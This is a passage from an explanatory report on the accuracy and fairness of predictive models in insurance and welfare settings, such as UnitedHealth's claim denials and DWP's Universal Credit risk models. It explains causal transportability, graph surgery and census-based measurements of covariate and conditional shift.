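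The best-known figure in the case, an alleged error rate of 90 percent, is based only on denials that patients appealed. The complaint alleges that patients won more than 90 percent of these appeals, but that only about 0.2 percent of members appealed. On those figures, 20 of every 10,000 denials would lead to an appeal and 18 of the appeals would succeed. The other 9,980 denials could all have been right or all have been wrong, so the share of wrongful denials could be anywhere from 0.18 to 99.98 percent. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, but some people with strong cases may be too ill or confused to do so.

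In February 2025 the judge dismissed several of the claims but let the plaintiffs continue arguing that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts with members. In late September, Wendell Potter, a former insurance executive and prominent critic of the industry, reported in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026) that the company had since been required to hand over internal information. That information could show how closely the insurer's decisions followed the predictions. Measuring how often those decisions were wrong would also require checking patients' medical records against Medicare's rules, including the records of patients who never appealed.

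### Choosing Universal Credit claims for review

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a model that picks out Universal Credit claims for staff to review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (19 November 2026). Universal Credit is the country's main means-tested benefit for people of working age. The department says staff will make all decisions, but researchers warn that the model could disadvantage some claimants.

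The model would feed an existing programme of checks called Targeted Case Reviews. The Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that these look for overpayments, underpayments and fraud. According to Beyond the Vote's (2026) summary of a parliamentary report, the programme has carried out 1.15 million reviews since August 2022 and saved £581 million, or about £505 per review. The department plans to spend £300 million to £400 million a year on it.

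More is known about an older DWP model that checks requests for Universal Credit advances, which are loans for people waiting for their first payment. The model has been in use since 2021, according to Trendall's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (2026), and refers requests it rates as high-risk to staff. The department made 1.4 million advances to new claimants, worth £0.8 billion, in the year to March 2025.

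DWP told MPs in December 2025 that the model had directly saved less than £5 million over three years, through about 7,000 requests that staff reviewed and rejected. The department credited wider improvements in its controls with preventing much more fraud. In July 2026 it sent MPs an assessment of the model's effectiveness (Public Accounts Committee, *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026).

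The department has checked the advances model for fairness. An internal analysis released in 2024 under freedom-of-information law found significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. DWP's *UC Advances model fairness assessment* (2025) covers the following financial year and describes its statistical analysis as experimental. DWP weighs any disparities against considerations such as the amount of fraud, the safeguards around the model and how long claimants wait for payment. It then judges whether the model remains a "reasonable and proportionate" control, so a measured disparity does not automatically count as a failure.

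The department does not appear to have published a similar assessment of the model now on trial, or a list of its inputs. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation since 2023, and what the results were for groups that equality law protects. In its reply, printed in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department said it does not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and gave no figures by group. The word "directly" leaves open the possibility that a model sends claims to staff for review.

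It is also unclear what outcome the new model predicts, which will affect whom it helps. Mistakes by public officials caused £1.2 billion of benefit underpayments and £1.0 billion of overpayments in 2024–25. A model trained to predict any error in a claim could lead staff to underpaid claimants, but one trained to predict only overpayments would not be trained to find them.

Entitlement depends on facts that bank and payroll records show only in part. A claimant with savings above £16,000 normally cannot receive Universal Credit, but certain sums do not count towards that limit, including compensation for people infected by contaminated blood in the National Health Service. A model that had bank balances as a feature but no column for the source of the money could rate people with this compensation as high-risk, alongside people whose savings do disqualify them. Staff might clear every compensation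 recipient, but only after a review that the recipient should not have had to go through.

A fairness check by age, sex or disability could easily miss this, because the people affected are few and spread across all those groups. The department would have to compare how often reviews found nothing wrong for people with exempt savings and for other claimants with similar balances. Staff learn the source of the money during a review, so the department could record it then, but only for people the model had already selected.

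## Moving a model to a place with different rules

Two cities can run the same voucher scheme but give vouchers to different shares of their tenants. They can also give vouchers to equal shares, but with one city's vouchers paying less of the rent. A landlord who uses one city's model in the other gets wrong predictions in both cases, but only a difference in shares has a simple correction. Causal graphs help distinguish the two cases.

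### Marking what differs

A causal graph is a diagram in which each variable is a node and an arrow runs from one node to another if the first variable directly affects the second. In a simplified graph for the landlord, credit history (*X*) and holding a voucher (*Z*) both have arrows to missed rent (*Y*), and credit history has an arrow to the voucher because agencies may consider it. Each variable also has a mechanism, which produces its value from the variables that point to it and from background factors outside the graph. Leaving out an arrow is also an assumption, so a graph without the arrow from *Z* to *Y* would imply that vouchers make no difference to missed rent.

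The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim extended causal graphs to pairs of populations, first in *Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations* and more fully in *External Validity* (2014). Their selection diagram is a causal graph with added square nodes, labelled *S*. A square points to each variable whose mechanism might differ between the source population and the destination. Any variable without a square is assumed to have the same mechanism in both. If every variable has a square, the two populations have no known mechanism in common, so the source data don't help.

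A relationship is transportable if every model that fits the diagram and the available data gives the same answer for the destination. The data can include observations from both populations and experiments from the source.

Pearl and Bareinboim's simplest example is a randomised trial in Los Angeles that measures a treatment's effect at each age. New York's population is older. If the only square points to age, the result for New York is

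$$P^*(y\mid do(x))=\sum_z P(y\mid do(x),z)\,P^*(z).$$

Here *P* refers to the source and *P*\* to the destination, *z* is age, and *do*(*x*) means that someone sets the treatment to *x* instead of letting people choose. Suppose the treatment cures 80 percent of younger patients and 50 percent of older ones. It then cures 71 percent of patients in a city where 30 percent of them are older, and 65 percent in a city where half are older.

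### Correcting for a different share of vouchers

The landlord wants a prediction, not the effect of a treatment. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) notes that the theory also covers statistical relationships such as *P*(*y*|*x*), which a classifier estimates. As before, the risk at a given credit score is the average of the risks with and without a voucher, weighted by the shares of people with that score who do and don't have one.

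If the only square points to the voucher, and no unrecorded factor affects both vouchers and missed rent, then people with the same credit score and voucher status have the same risk in both cities. The landlord can therefore combine the source's risks with the destination's voucher shares:

$$P^*(y\mid x)=\sum_z P(y\mid x,z)\,P^*(z\mid x).$$

In the running example, 10 percent of low-credit applicants held vouchers. The risk of missed rent was 6 percent with a voucher and 20 percent without, and the model predicted 18.6 percent for everyone. If 40 percent of such applicants hold vouchers in the new location, their average risk is 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 20 = 14.4 percent.

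An uncorrected model would still predict 18.6 percent. Its errors for individuals are the same as before, but there are now four times as many holders. The errors therefore no longer cancel, and the predictions are 4.2 points too high on average.

Whether this counts as a covariate shift or a conditional shift depends on the table. With a voucher column, the cities differ only in how common each combination of features is, which is a covariate shift. Without the column, people with identical features have different outcomes in the two cities, which is a conditional shift. (The next section reports measurements of both kinds between US states.)

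The weights have to be the voucher shares at each credit score. If 40 percent of low-credit applicants but 15 percent of all applicants hold vouchers, using the overall share would give 17.9 percent instead of 14.4. The Los Angeles formula can use the overall age distribution because the trial assigns treatment without regard to age. Ploddi, Sperrin and colleagues (2024) review methods for clinical prediction models in *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*. The prediction formula they print uses the overall share, which is correct only if *Z* is unrelated to *X* in the destination.

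The landlord needs only the voucher shares from the destination, not payment histories, but the source records must show which tenants had vouchers. Without that information, the landlord knows only that 18.6 percent of low-credit tenants in the source missed rent. If vouchers cut the risk from 20 to 6 percent, the destination's average is 14.4 percent, but if they have no effect, it is 18.6 percent. Both possibilities fit the source records exactly, so the average is not transportable, however many tenants are on file.

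The source must also contain both tenants with vouchers and tenants without them. *Variable selection for transportability* (2019) requires, in general, that every value of *Z* that occurs in the destination have some chance of occurring in the source. If the destination has vouchers, a source city that has never had them fails this condition even if its records are perfect, because every entry in the voucher column will be zero.

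Several methods that Ploddi and colleagues reviewed give more weight to training cases that resemble people in the destination. These methods assume that people with the same features have the same risk in both places. If a landlord's data had no voucher column, the methods would change the mix of credit scores but not the 18.6 percent figure for low-credit applicants.

How each city chooses its voucher holders can also matter. Suppose the source city requires a long application, so its holders are unusually organised people who would mostly have paid on time anyway. If the destination automatically gives vouchers to 40 percent of low-credit tenants, its holders will include less organised people, and their risk of missing rent may well be above 6 percent. The formula fails here because an unrecorded trait, how organised a tenant is, affects both who gets a voucher and who misses rent. The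 problem would not arise if both cities chose holders by lottery among tenants with the same credit score.

Even when the formula works, it corrects only the average. A prediction of 14.4 percent for everyone is still 8.4 percentage points too high for voucher holders and 5.6 points too low for people without vouchers.

### When a stand-in stops working

Pearl and Bareinboim change one detail of the Los Angeles example to show that researchers can't choose the right correction from data alone. In the new version, nobody recorded age, and *z* is skill in a language, which tends to go with age but doesn't affect the treatment or the outcome. New York's residents have different language skills from those in Los Angeles. The Los Angeles result applies unchanged if New Yorkers are the same age but learned the language earlier, but it may need adjusting if they are older. Records of treatment,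 outcome and language skill can look the same in both cases, so researchers have to know why the skills differ.

The same thing can happen to the list of buildings used in place of the voucher column. The model predicted an average risk of 10.7 percent for the 135 applicants from buildings where many tenants had vouchers, because 90 of them held one. Suppose the housing agency then helps families move until voucher holders make up 10 percent of applicants both from the listed buildings and from everywhere else. The city has as many vouchers as before, and each one helps as much. But applicants from the listed buildings now have an average risk of 18.6 percent, and a model that still uses the old list predicts 10.7 percent, about 8 percentage points too low.

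The move would not affect a model with a voucher column. The stand-in depended on a second rule, about where families could use their vouchers, which a developer could easily have overlooked.

### When the rule changes the outcome

Now suppose the destination's vouchers pay half as much of the rent. People with the same credit score and voucher status no longer have the same risk in both cities, so the square points to missed rent itself. If voucher holders' risk there is 13 percent instead of 6, the average is 0.4 × 13 + 0.6 × 20 = 17.2 percent. The formula still gives 14.4 percent because the credit scores and voucher shares are the same as before. Reweighting the source records cannot produce the 13 percent figure, since nobody in those records had such a voucher.

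One remedy is to collect outcomes in the destination by waiting to see who misses rent. Pearl and Bareinboim call a relationship "trivially transportable" if the destination's data alone are enough to estimate it. For the landlord, relying on those data would amount to building a new model.

The other remedy is to make a further assumption. If the source's vouchers pay 70 percent of the rent and lower the risk by 14 points, the landlord might assume that each percentage point of rent paid lowers the risk by 0.2 points. A voucher paying 35 percent would then lower the risk by 7 points, to 13 percent. The assumption could easily be wrong, because tenants might cope well until their own share of the rent passes some limit and then start to miss payments.

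Better records would replace some of this guesswork with evidence. Even within one scheme, the agency's share of the rent varies between families. It was 69 percent for Mary Louis and 57 percent for Monica Douglas. A developer who records the amount of each voucher, instead of only whether a family has one, can estimate how risk changes with the amount. If the amount accounts for the whole difference between the schemes, the square moves from the outcome to a recorded feature, and the formula works again. The formula still can't cover amounts that no family in the source received.

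This method requires knowing where to put the squares, which mark the differences between the two places. Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that this takes more knowledge than drawing a causal graph for a single population. Differences in rules are relatively easy to find because governments publish them. A developer can compare the written rules of two voucher schemes before anyone has missed a payment. But the developer has to know that vouchers exist, and people who leave them out of the data may not have thought of them at all.

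### Cutting out the part that may change

A company that sells a model to many customers may not know where they will use it. *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2019) proposes graph surgery, a method that needs no data from those places. It does require a selection diagram that marks which mechanisms may change, and its predictions don't depend on those mechanisms.

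Their example is a tool for diagnosing lung cancer from two recorded features, chest pain and aspirin use. Smoking raises the risk of cancer, but nobody recorded it. Doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers because smoking also raises the risk of heart disease, and aspirin relieves chest pain. Pain follows from cancer and aspirin in the same way everywhere, but each hospital has its own policy on prescribing aspirin. The method works as follows:

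1. Draw the graph and point a square at aspirin, because the prescribing policy may change.
2. List the recorded variables that the squares affect directly or through unrecorded variables. Here the list contains only aspirin.
3. Delete every arrow into the variables on the list, as if someone had set each patient's aspirin use by hand. The probability of a full record is a product with one factor for each variable given its causes, and this step removes the factor for aspirin.
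4. Predict the outcome from the factors that remain.
5. Check with an existing algorithm that the recorded data are enough to calculate the result. If there are several usable versions with different features, keep the one with the smallest error on held-out source data. If there are none, stop.

With *T* for cancer, *C* for chest pain and *A* for aspirin, the prediction is

$$P(T\mid C,do(A))\ \propto\ P(T)\,P(C\mid T,A).$$

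Suppose that 10 percent of all patients have lung cancer, but 25 percent of those on aspirin do, because most of them smoke. Among patients on aspirin, 40 percent of those with cancer have chest pain, compared with 10 percent of those without cancer. For a patient who takes aspirin and has chest pain, an ordinary model uses the 25 percent rate and gives a 57 percent chance of cancer, while graph surgery uses the 10 percent rate and gives 31 percent.

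The surgery estimate still accounts for aspirin's effect on pain, but it no longer uses aspirin as evidence that a patient probably smokes. In a hospital that prescribes aspirin without regard to smoking, the surgery estimate of 31 percent is right and the ordinary model's estimate is 26 points too high. In a hospital with the original policy, the ordinary model is right and the surgery estimate is 26 points too low.

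A simpler approach is to drop features until the rest have a stable relationship with the outcome. Here that means dropping both, because the relationship between chest pain and the outcome also depends on who takes aspirin. The model would then predict 10 percent for every patient. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that surgery works whenever dropping features does, and also in some cases where dropping features fails.

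If the mechanism that produces the outcome may change, surgery can predict the outcome only from its consequences. A diagnostic tool can use pain, for example, because cancer causes it. For a landlord without a voucher column, the square points to unrecorded vouchers, which affect missed rent, so missed rent goes on the list in step 2. An application form contains no consequences of rent that the applicant has yet to miss, so the procedure stops without producing a model. With a voucher column, surgery doesn't have to discard any information in the simple graph, because the risk given credit and voucher status is already stable.

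Subbaswamy and colleagues tested surgery in simulations based on the aspirin example, varying how strongly smoking influenced prescriptions. Ordinary regression was more accurate when the policy was close to those in the training data, but its error grew quickly as the policy moved further from them, while the error of surgery hardly changed. They also predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, training on three seasons of a year and testing on the fourth. Of the four methods compared, surgery had the lowest error in three of the eight tests and the highest in two. Nobody knew the true graph for these data, so the researchers had to guess it.

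*A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, a companion paper by Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), used the same rentals to compare two models. One used all the weather features, and the other used only humidity and wind speed, whose relationship with rentals seemed stable. In new seasons, the full model had the lower average squared error, 51 against 58, but its errors ranged over 105 points from best to worst, compared with 35 for the smaller model. The better choice depends on how much harm a season of very large errors would do.

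The companion paper also draws the pneumonia case as a graph, in which the arrow from asthma to intensive care is unstable because it depends on the hospital's admission policy. If the records had included intensive care, the risk of death given pneumonia, asthma and intensive care would have been the same under any admission policy.

### A test on sixteen tasks

Many researchers have concluded more broadly from such theory that a model restricted to the causes of an outcome should work better in new settings than one that uses every available feature. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 prediction tasks that use tabular data. These included predicting who receives food stamps, has public health insurance, is poor or has diabetes. Each dataset was divided into domains, such as racial groups in the diabetes task, so the researchers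 could train a model on some domains and test it on another.

The researchers sorted the features of each task using published research and, for some hospital tasks, a doctor's advice. "Causal" features almost certainly influence the outcome, and the outcome is unlikely to influence them. The "arguably causal" group includes these features and those where the influence might run both ways. For diabetes, 4 of the 25 features were causal and 17 were arguably causal. The researchers trained about 42,000 models for the main results.

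Models with all the features were the most accurate in all 16 tasks, both in the training domains and in the new one, allowing for statistical error. Models with arguably causal features did better than models with only causal ones. When moved to the new domain, the causal models lost significantly more accuracy in 7 tasks. They lost clearly less in only one, predicting deaths in hospital, because they predicted the more common outcome for everyone.

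In the five tasks that included consequences of the outcome as features, Nastl and Hardt found that adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain. They count current health insurance as a consequence of diabetes, for example, because the cost of treatment gives people a reason to get cover. Models that used only these consequences sometimes did extremely badly in the new domain. Training methods meant to find stable causal relationships did no better than standard methods using the arguably causal features.

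This is strong evidence against dropping non-causal features as a general precaution, but, as Nastl and Hardt say, it is not evidence against the theory. The theory's guarantee requires the features to include every direct cause of the outcome, and it concerns the worst possible change to those features. Real tables rarely include every direct cause, and the changes in these 16 tasks may have been mild.

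A missing institutional fact violates the first condition, which may help explain the result. Suppose vouchers affect missed rent but the data have no column for them. The applicant's last building is then useful because it partly indicates who has a voucher. The building does not cause missed rent, so a developer who keeps only causes will discard it and lose the model's only information about vouchers. Nastl and Hardt suggest a different explanation. If the domains contain the same kinds of people in different proportions, the best predictor in one is also the best in the others.

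The experiment also did not test graph surgery, which starts from a diagram of what may change rather than simply discarding non-causal features. It measured accuracy over everyone in a domain, which can be high even when predictions for a small group of benefit recipients are badly wrong.

Nastl and Hardt mention two tasks where other research suggests that causal methods do help: predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital, and predicting deaths in hospital after a change of clinical information system. In both, someone changed a known procedure that had shaped the records. A developer who knows of such a change has a reason to distrust particular features. Without such a reason, using all the features seems the better default.

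Ploddi and colleagues searched 1,761 articles and found only 18 on building clinical models to work in new populations. They note that developers rarely use such methods, and that those based on causal graphs depend heavily on the graph being right.

### Bounds when there is no formula

Bareinboim and Pearl's *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives a procedure that finds a transport formula for the effect of a treatment if one exists. If the procedure fails, that proves there is no formula. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) points out that each result applies to only one quantity, so a failure for one doesn't rule out a formula for another.

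Recent work asks what a developer can still learn after a failure. The landlord without a voucher column is a case simple enough to do by hand. Let *r*₁ be the unknown risk for voucher holders. The source average of 18.6 percent, with 10 percent holding vouchers, fixes the risk for everyone else at (0.186 − 0.1*r*₁)/0.9. If 40 percent hold vouchers in the destination, its average is

$$0.4\,r_1+0.6\times\frac{0.186-0.1\,r_1}{0.9}\approx 0.124+0.333\,r_1.$$

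Since *r*₁ is between 0 and 1, the average lies between 12.4 and 45.7 percent. If the landlord is also sure that vouchers don't raise the risk, *r*₁ is at most 18.6 percent, and so is the average. The landlord would then know that the old model's prediction is either right or too high.

This is an example of partial transportability. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025) defines a causal effect as partially transportable if it has any valid bound narrower than 0 to 100 percent. Even the wider range here would meet that definition, which does not require a bound to be narrow enough to be useful.

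Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, bound a model's error in an unobserved population. Their method considers every destination that fits the source data and the selection diagram, and finds the one where the model does worst. In one of their artificial examples, an outcome has ten recorded causes and a hidden one. A feature *W* reveals the hidden cause in the two sources but not in the destination. Another feature, *Z*, is mainly a consequence of the outcome, and its mechanism is the same everywhere.

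| Features used | Error in source 1 | Error in source 2 | Error in destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten causes and *W* | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| Ten causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| *Z* only | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The causes alone give a stable prediction, but the consequence gives a much better one that is nearly as stable. Theory based on selection diagrams therefore doesn't imply that models should use only causes, which makes Nastl and Hardt's results less surprising. In the worst destination the diagram allows, the model with *W* is wrong 90 percent of the time, and the model with *Z* about 5 percent.

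Jalaldoust and colleagues also use the bound to train models. Their program finds the destination where the current model does worst, generates artificial data from it, retrains the model on all the data generated so far, and repeats until the worst error stops rising. They tested it on images of coloured digits. Colour went with the correct answer in the training data but might not elsewhere. Their method's worst-case error was about 25 percent, compared with 95 percent for ordinary training. The comparison is uneven, as they acknowledge, because only their method had the diagram, which marked colour as unreliable.

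Bounds are most useful before outcomes arrive from the destination. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (2025) studies a small example in which source data cannot determine *P*(*y*|*x*) at the destination but do limit its possible values. A predictor based on these bounds clearly outperformed one trained only on destination cases when those cases were few, but the advantage disappeared as more became available.

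Most of these methods take the diagram as given. *Transportability without Graphs* (2025) describes a way to search for suitable adjustment variables when the diagram is unknown, but it can choose only among recorded variables. A wrong diagram can also make a bound false. For instance, if the destination has weaker protection against sudden rent increases, tenants without vouchers may miss rent more often than in the source, and the average could exceed 18.6 percent.

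Records from a third place can sometimes fill the gap. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) gives an example in which two sources each supply part of a formula, although neither resembles the destination as a whole. Similarly, a city that recorded vouchers could supply the landlord's missing 6 and 20 percent, even if its voucher share was quite different, as long as vouchers affect missed rent the same way there as in the destination.

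## What census experiments show about missing variables

When a model loses accuracy in a new place, the cause is usually a combination of covariate shift (a different mix of features) and conditional shift (different outcomes for people with the same features). Researchers have measured how much each contributes using the American Community Survey, a large yearly survey by the US Census Bureau. The survey has more columns than any one model uses, so they can remove a variable or add one and see how much of the loss it explains.

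### Dividing up a loss of accuracy

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) describes a method called distribution shift decomposition (DISDE). It needs a trained model and a sample of people, with their outcomes, from both the source and destination populations.

People with the same features can be compared only if both populations contain some. If nobody in the source is over 70, its records can't show how a 70-year-old there would have fared. DISDE therefore makes the comparison in an imaginary shared population, consisting mostly of the kinds of people who are common in both places:

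$$s(x)\ \propto\ \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}.$$

Here *p*(*x*) and *q*(*x*) are how common the features *x* are in the source and the destination. Nobody can draw a sample from the shared population, so the method imitates one by reweighting the real records:

1. Measure the model's error rate in the source, *E*<sub>P</sub>, and in the destination, *E*<sub>Q</sub>, on records that it did not see in training.
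2. Pool the two sets of records without their outcomes, and train a second model to guess which place each record came from. Call its estimated probability that a record came from the destination π(*x*).
3. Weight each source record by π(*x*) and each destination record by 1 − π(*x*). (If the two samples differ in size, the weights need a further adjustment.) Records that are obviously from one place then count for little.
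4. Calculate the weighted error rate in the source records, *S*<sub>P</sub>, and in the destination records, *S*<sub>Q</sub>.
5. Split the total change in error into three differences:

$$E_Q-E_P=\underbrace{(S_P-E_P)}_{\text{covariate}}+\underbrace{(S_Q-S_P)}_{\text{conditional}}+\underbrace{(E_Q-S_Q)}_{\text{covariate}}.$$

Suppose 50 percent of a landlord's tenants in the source city have low credit scores, compared with 80 percent in the destination city. The model is wrong about 5 percent of high-credit tenants in both cities, but its error rate for low-credit tenants is 20 percent in the source and 30 percent in the destination. Its overall error rate therefore doubles, from 12.5 to 25 percent. Under the formula, 68 percent of the shared population has low credit, so the weighted error rates are 15.2 percent for the source and 22.1 percent for the destination. About 6.8 points of the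 12.5-point increase come from conditional shift and 5.7 from covariate shift.

Different causes of lost accuracy have different remedies. Cai and colleagues trained a model to predict whether people had jobs, using data in which people aged 25 or under were overrepresented. Its predictions were correct for 69 percent of the general population. Most of the loss in accuracy came from covariate shift, and reweighting the same training data raised accuracy to 80 percent. When the training data contained nobody over 25, reweighting could not make up for the missing ages, but collecting data on people of all ages raised accuracy from 66 to 73 percent.

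Neither remedy deals with a missing variable. The researchers created this problem deliberately by training an employment model on 2018 West Virginia data that omitted education, then using it in Maryland. Education affects employment, and people in Maryland tend to have more of it, so people with the same remaining features had different chances of being employed in the two states. The model's accuracy was 70 percent in West Virginia and 61 percent in Maryland, and DISDE attributed a substantial part of the loss to conditional shift. When the researchers added education to the West Virginia data and retrained the model, its accuracy in Maryland rose to about 70 percent without any training data from that state.

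In this test the researchers knew which column was missing because they had removed it themselves. DISDE can show that people with the same features fare differently in two places, but an analyst still has to work out why. DISDE also can't detect an omission that does the same harm in both places. If two cities hand out the same vouchers in the same way, a model without a voucher column loses no accuracy when moved from one to the other, although it overstates the risk of voucher holders in both.

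### How often large losses come from conditional shift

Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied DISDE to many real moves between places and years. Their collection of tests, WhyShift, draws on census, taxi and traffic-accident data. They give details for seven moves, measured with XGBoost, a widely used program that combines many small decision trees:

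| Prediction | Source and destination | Loss of accuracy | Share due to conditional shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% |
| Change of address | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 points | 82% |
| Taxi ride of 30 minutes or more | New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 points | 62% |
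| Severe traffic accident | California to Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% |
| Income above $50,000 | Younger to older Californians | 11.2 points | 0% |

The researchers constructed the last case to produce covariate shift, by changing the mix of ages within one state.

The paper also reports on 169 pairs of populations in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. Conditional shift accounted for over half of the loss in 87.2 percent of these pairs, and for over 60 percent of the loss in 70.2 percent. Elsewhere the paper says that 80 percent of the pairs suffered "primarily" from conditional shift, and Namkoong's later slides, *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, repeat that figure. Neither source defines "primarily", so the 87.2 percent figure is easier to interpret.

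On either figure, conditional shift was the main cause of most large losses. The count leaves out pairs with smaller losses, so it does not show that conditional shift dominates in every move. Many of the 169 pairs also share a source state, so they are not all independent.

Liu and colleagues conjecture that missing features are the reason. A photograph usually contains most of the information needed to identify the object in it, but a row in a census table leaves out much about a person's circumstances. Prices, job markets and laws vary between states, and any of them could change outcomes without changing the recorded features.

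Differences between demographic groups in the same data were much smaller. In several standard datasets, the researchers trained a model on the largest group, such as white men, and tested it on the smallest, such as non-white women. Its error rate was only slightly above the lowest they could achieve for that group. Perhaps this is because groups in the same place share an economy and most laws. If so, a developer who checks a model only by race and sex could miss problems that appear when it is used in another state.

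Choosing a different training method did not solve the problem. Liu and colleagues compared 22 methods, including several designed to withstand changes in the population. A revised version of the paper, *On the Need of a Modeling Language for Distribution Shifts* (2023), concludes that these robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. Accuracy in the source also predicted accuracy in the destination poorly when conditional shift was strong. Across the models tested in California and Puerto Rico, source accuracy explained only 19 percent of the variation in destination accuracy, compared with 84 percent in the test where ages changed.

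### From California to Puerto Rico

The income test is the most informative of the seven because the researchers searched for the missing variable. They trained a model on 20,000 people in California to predict who earned more than $50,000, then applied it to Puerto Rico, where they had 4,000 records. Accuracy was 81.4 percent in California and 71.8 percent in Puerto Rico, and Liu and colleagues report the drop as 10.3 points.

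To find out who was affected, the researchers trained one income model on Californian records and another on Puerto Rican ones, both weighted towards the shared population. They calculated the gap between the two models' predictions for each person. They then fitted a shallow decision tree to the gaps to describe the people whose predictions differed most.

With XGBoost, the search pointed to college-educated people, particularly women over 30, who worked about 35 to 49 hours a week in fields such as management, business, finance, law and education. The researchers reasoned that these jobs require communication, and that Puerto Rico is mainly Spanish-speaking. The income dataset had no column for language, but the census survey did ask about English proficiency, so they added the answers and retrained the model. Accuracy was now 81.5 percent in California and 79.7 percent in Puerto Rico,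 and the reported drop had shrunk from 10.3 points to 2.1. (Both reported drops are slightly larger than the gaps between the printed accuracies, which are 9.6 and 1.8 points.)

The experiment shows how omitting a variable can make a model perform worse in a new setting. However, the omitted variable, English proficiency, is a personal trait, not an institutional fact established by a rule.

The step from occupations to language was also a guess, though a good one. The same search with a neural network picked out college-educated women aged 39 or older who worked more than 35.5 hours a week. That description includes no occupations, and it is hard to see how it would have led anyone to language.

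The improvement also doesn't prove that language causes the difference in incomes. In the data, 89.4 percent of people in Puerto Rico earned $50,000 or less, compared with 58.9 percent in California. If Californians with poor English tend to earn less, a model with the new column will predict lower incomes for most Puerto Ricans, and those predictions will usually be right whatever the reason for the low incomes. English could partly be a stand-in for living in Puerto Rico, as the list of buildings was for vouchers. Liu and colleagues say only that the absence of the language column "may be one cause" of the shift.

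Predicting a low income for every person in Puerto Rico would have been correct 89.4 percent of the time, compared with 79.7 percent for the repaired model.

The California model also lost accuracy in South Dakota, but evidently not because of language, since adding the language column made no significant difference there. A feature that helps when a model is moved to one place may not help when it is moved to another.

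Adding 250 Puerto Rican records, with their outcomes, from the region that the search had identified improved accuracy more than adding 250 chosen at random from the whole territory. Choosing records this way could save money when outcomes are expensive to collect, but the search first needs some outcomes from the destination.

### Public insurance in Nebraska and Louisiana

A missing rule is a more likely explanation for the drop in accuracy in the insurance test. The model predicts whether low-income people who are not eligible for Medicare have public health insurance, which for them is mostly Medicaid. A model trained on data from Nebraska was 16.5 points less accurate in Louisiana, and conditional shift accounted for 62 percent of that drop.

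The two states had different Medicaid rules for much of the last decade. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 gave states federal money to extend Medicaid to households with incomes up to 138 percent of the federal poverty line. States could choose whether and when to do so, and 40 had done it by 2024 (Xia, Yan and Wainwright, 2025, *Inference under Staggered Adoption*). Louisiana's expansion took effect in July 2016 and Nebraska's in October 2020.

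The data for this test seem to be from 2018, the year Cai and colleagues also used. If so, poor adults without children could generally get Medicaid in Louisiana but not in Nebraska, even if their census records were identical. A model trained on Nebraska data would tend to predict that such people are not covered, and would be wrong about many of them in Louisiana. The same would be true of data from any year from 2017 to 2019.

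Liu and colleagues do not draw this connection, and no experiment has tested it, but two other findings are consistent with it. In Namkoong's slides, income's relationship with public coverage differs more between the two states than any other feature's does, as one would expect if the income limits differ. Xia and colleagues estimate that expansion substantially reduced the share of people without insurance.

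The New York test gives some reason for caution because conditional shift explained only 13 percent of a 6.4-point loss, less than one point, even though the state expanded Medicaid in 2014, between the two years compared. New York had already covered many poor adults without children before 2014, so its rules may have changed less. But Nebraska and Louisiana differ in many ways besides Medicaid, including their job markets and how many employers offer insurance.

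A researcher could test this explanation by repeating the comparison with other years of the survey. Neither state had expanded Medicaid in 2015, and both had by 2021. If the difference in rules caused most of the conditional shift, the shift should be small in 2015, large from 2017 to 2019, and small again once Nebraska's expansion had taken full effect.

Adding a column for whether a person's state had expanded Medicaid would not have fixed the Nebraska model, because every Nebraskan would have had the same entry. A column for whether each person met their state's income limit would vary within Nebraska, since some people there qualified under the older rules. The model could then learn how often eligible people enrol. However, those who qualified in Nebraska, such as very poor parents, may enrol at a different rate from the adults who became eligible when Louisiana expanded Medicaid.

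### People with and without disabilities

Rules can also differ between people in the same state. In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) assembled 15 prediction tasks in which the people a model learns from differ by design from the people it is tested on. In their version of the public insurance task, the two groups differ in disability status. Accuracy was 14.46 percentage points lower for the group the model had not learned from.

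In the United States, a disability can qualify a poor person for Medicaid, and that rule probably accounts for some of this gap. A column for disability would not have helped, because everyone in the training data had the same disability status. People with disabilities also differ from others in age, work and health, so the 14.46 points include covariate shift as well. Gardner and colleagues did not set out to separate the kinds of shift.

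Models for other public programmes lost less accuracy. One that predicted which families received food stamps lost only 2.39 points in a new region, even though states differ in their eligibility rules, so different rules evidently do not always cause a large fall in overall accuracy. A fall in overall accuracy is also a poor measure of harm to a small group, as the case of the electricity company's customers showed.

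### Inferring hidden causes

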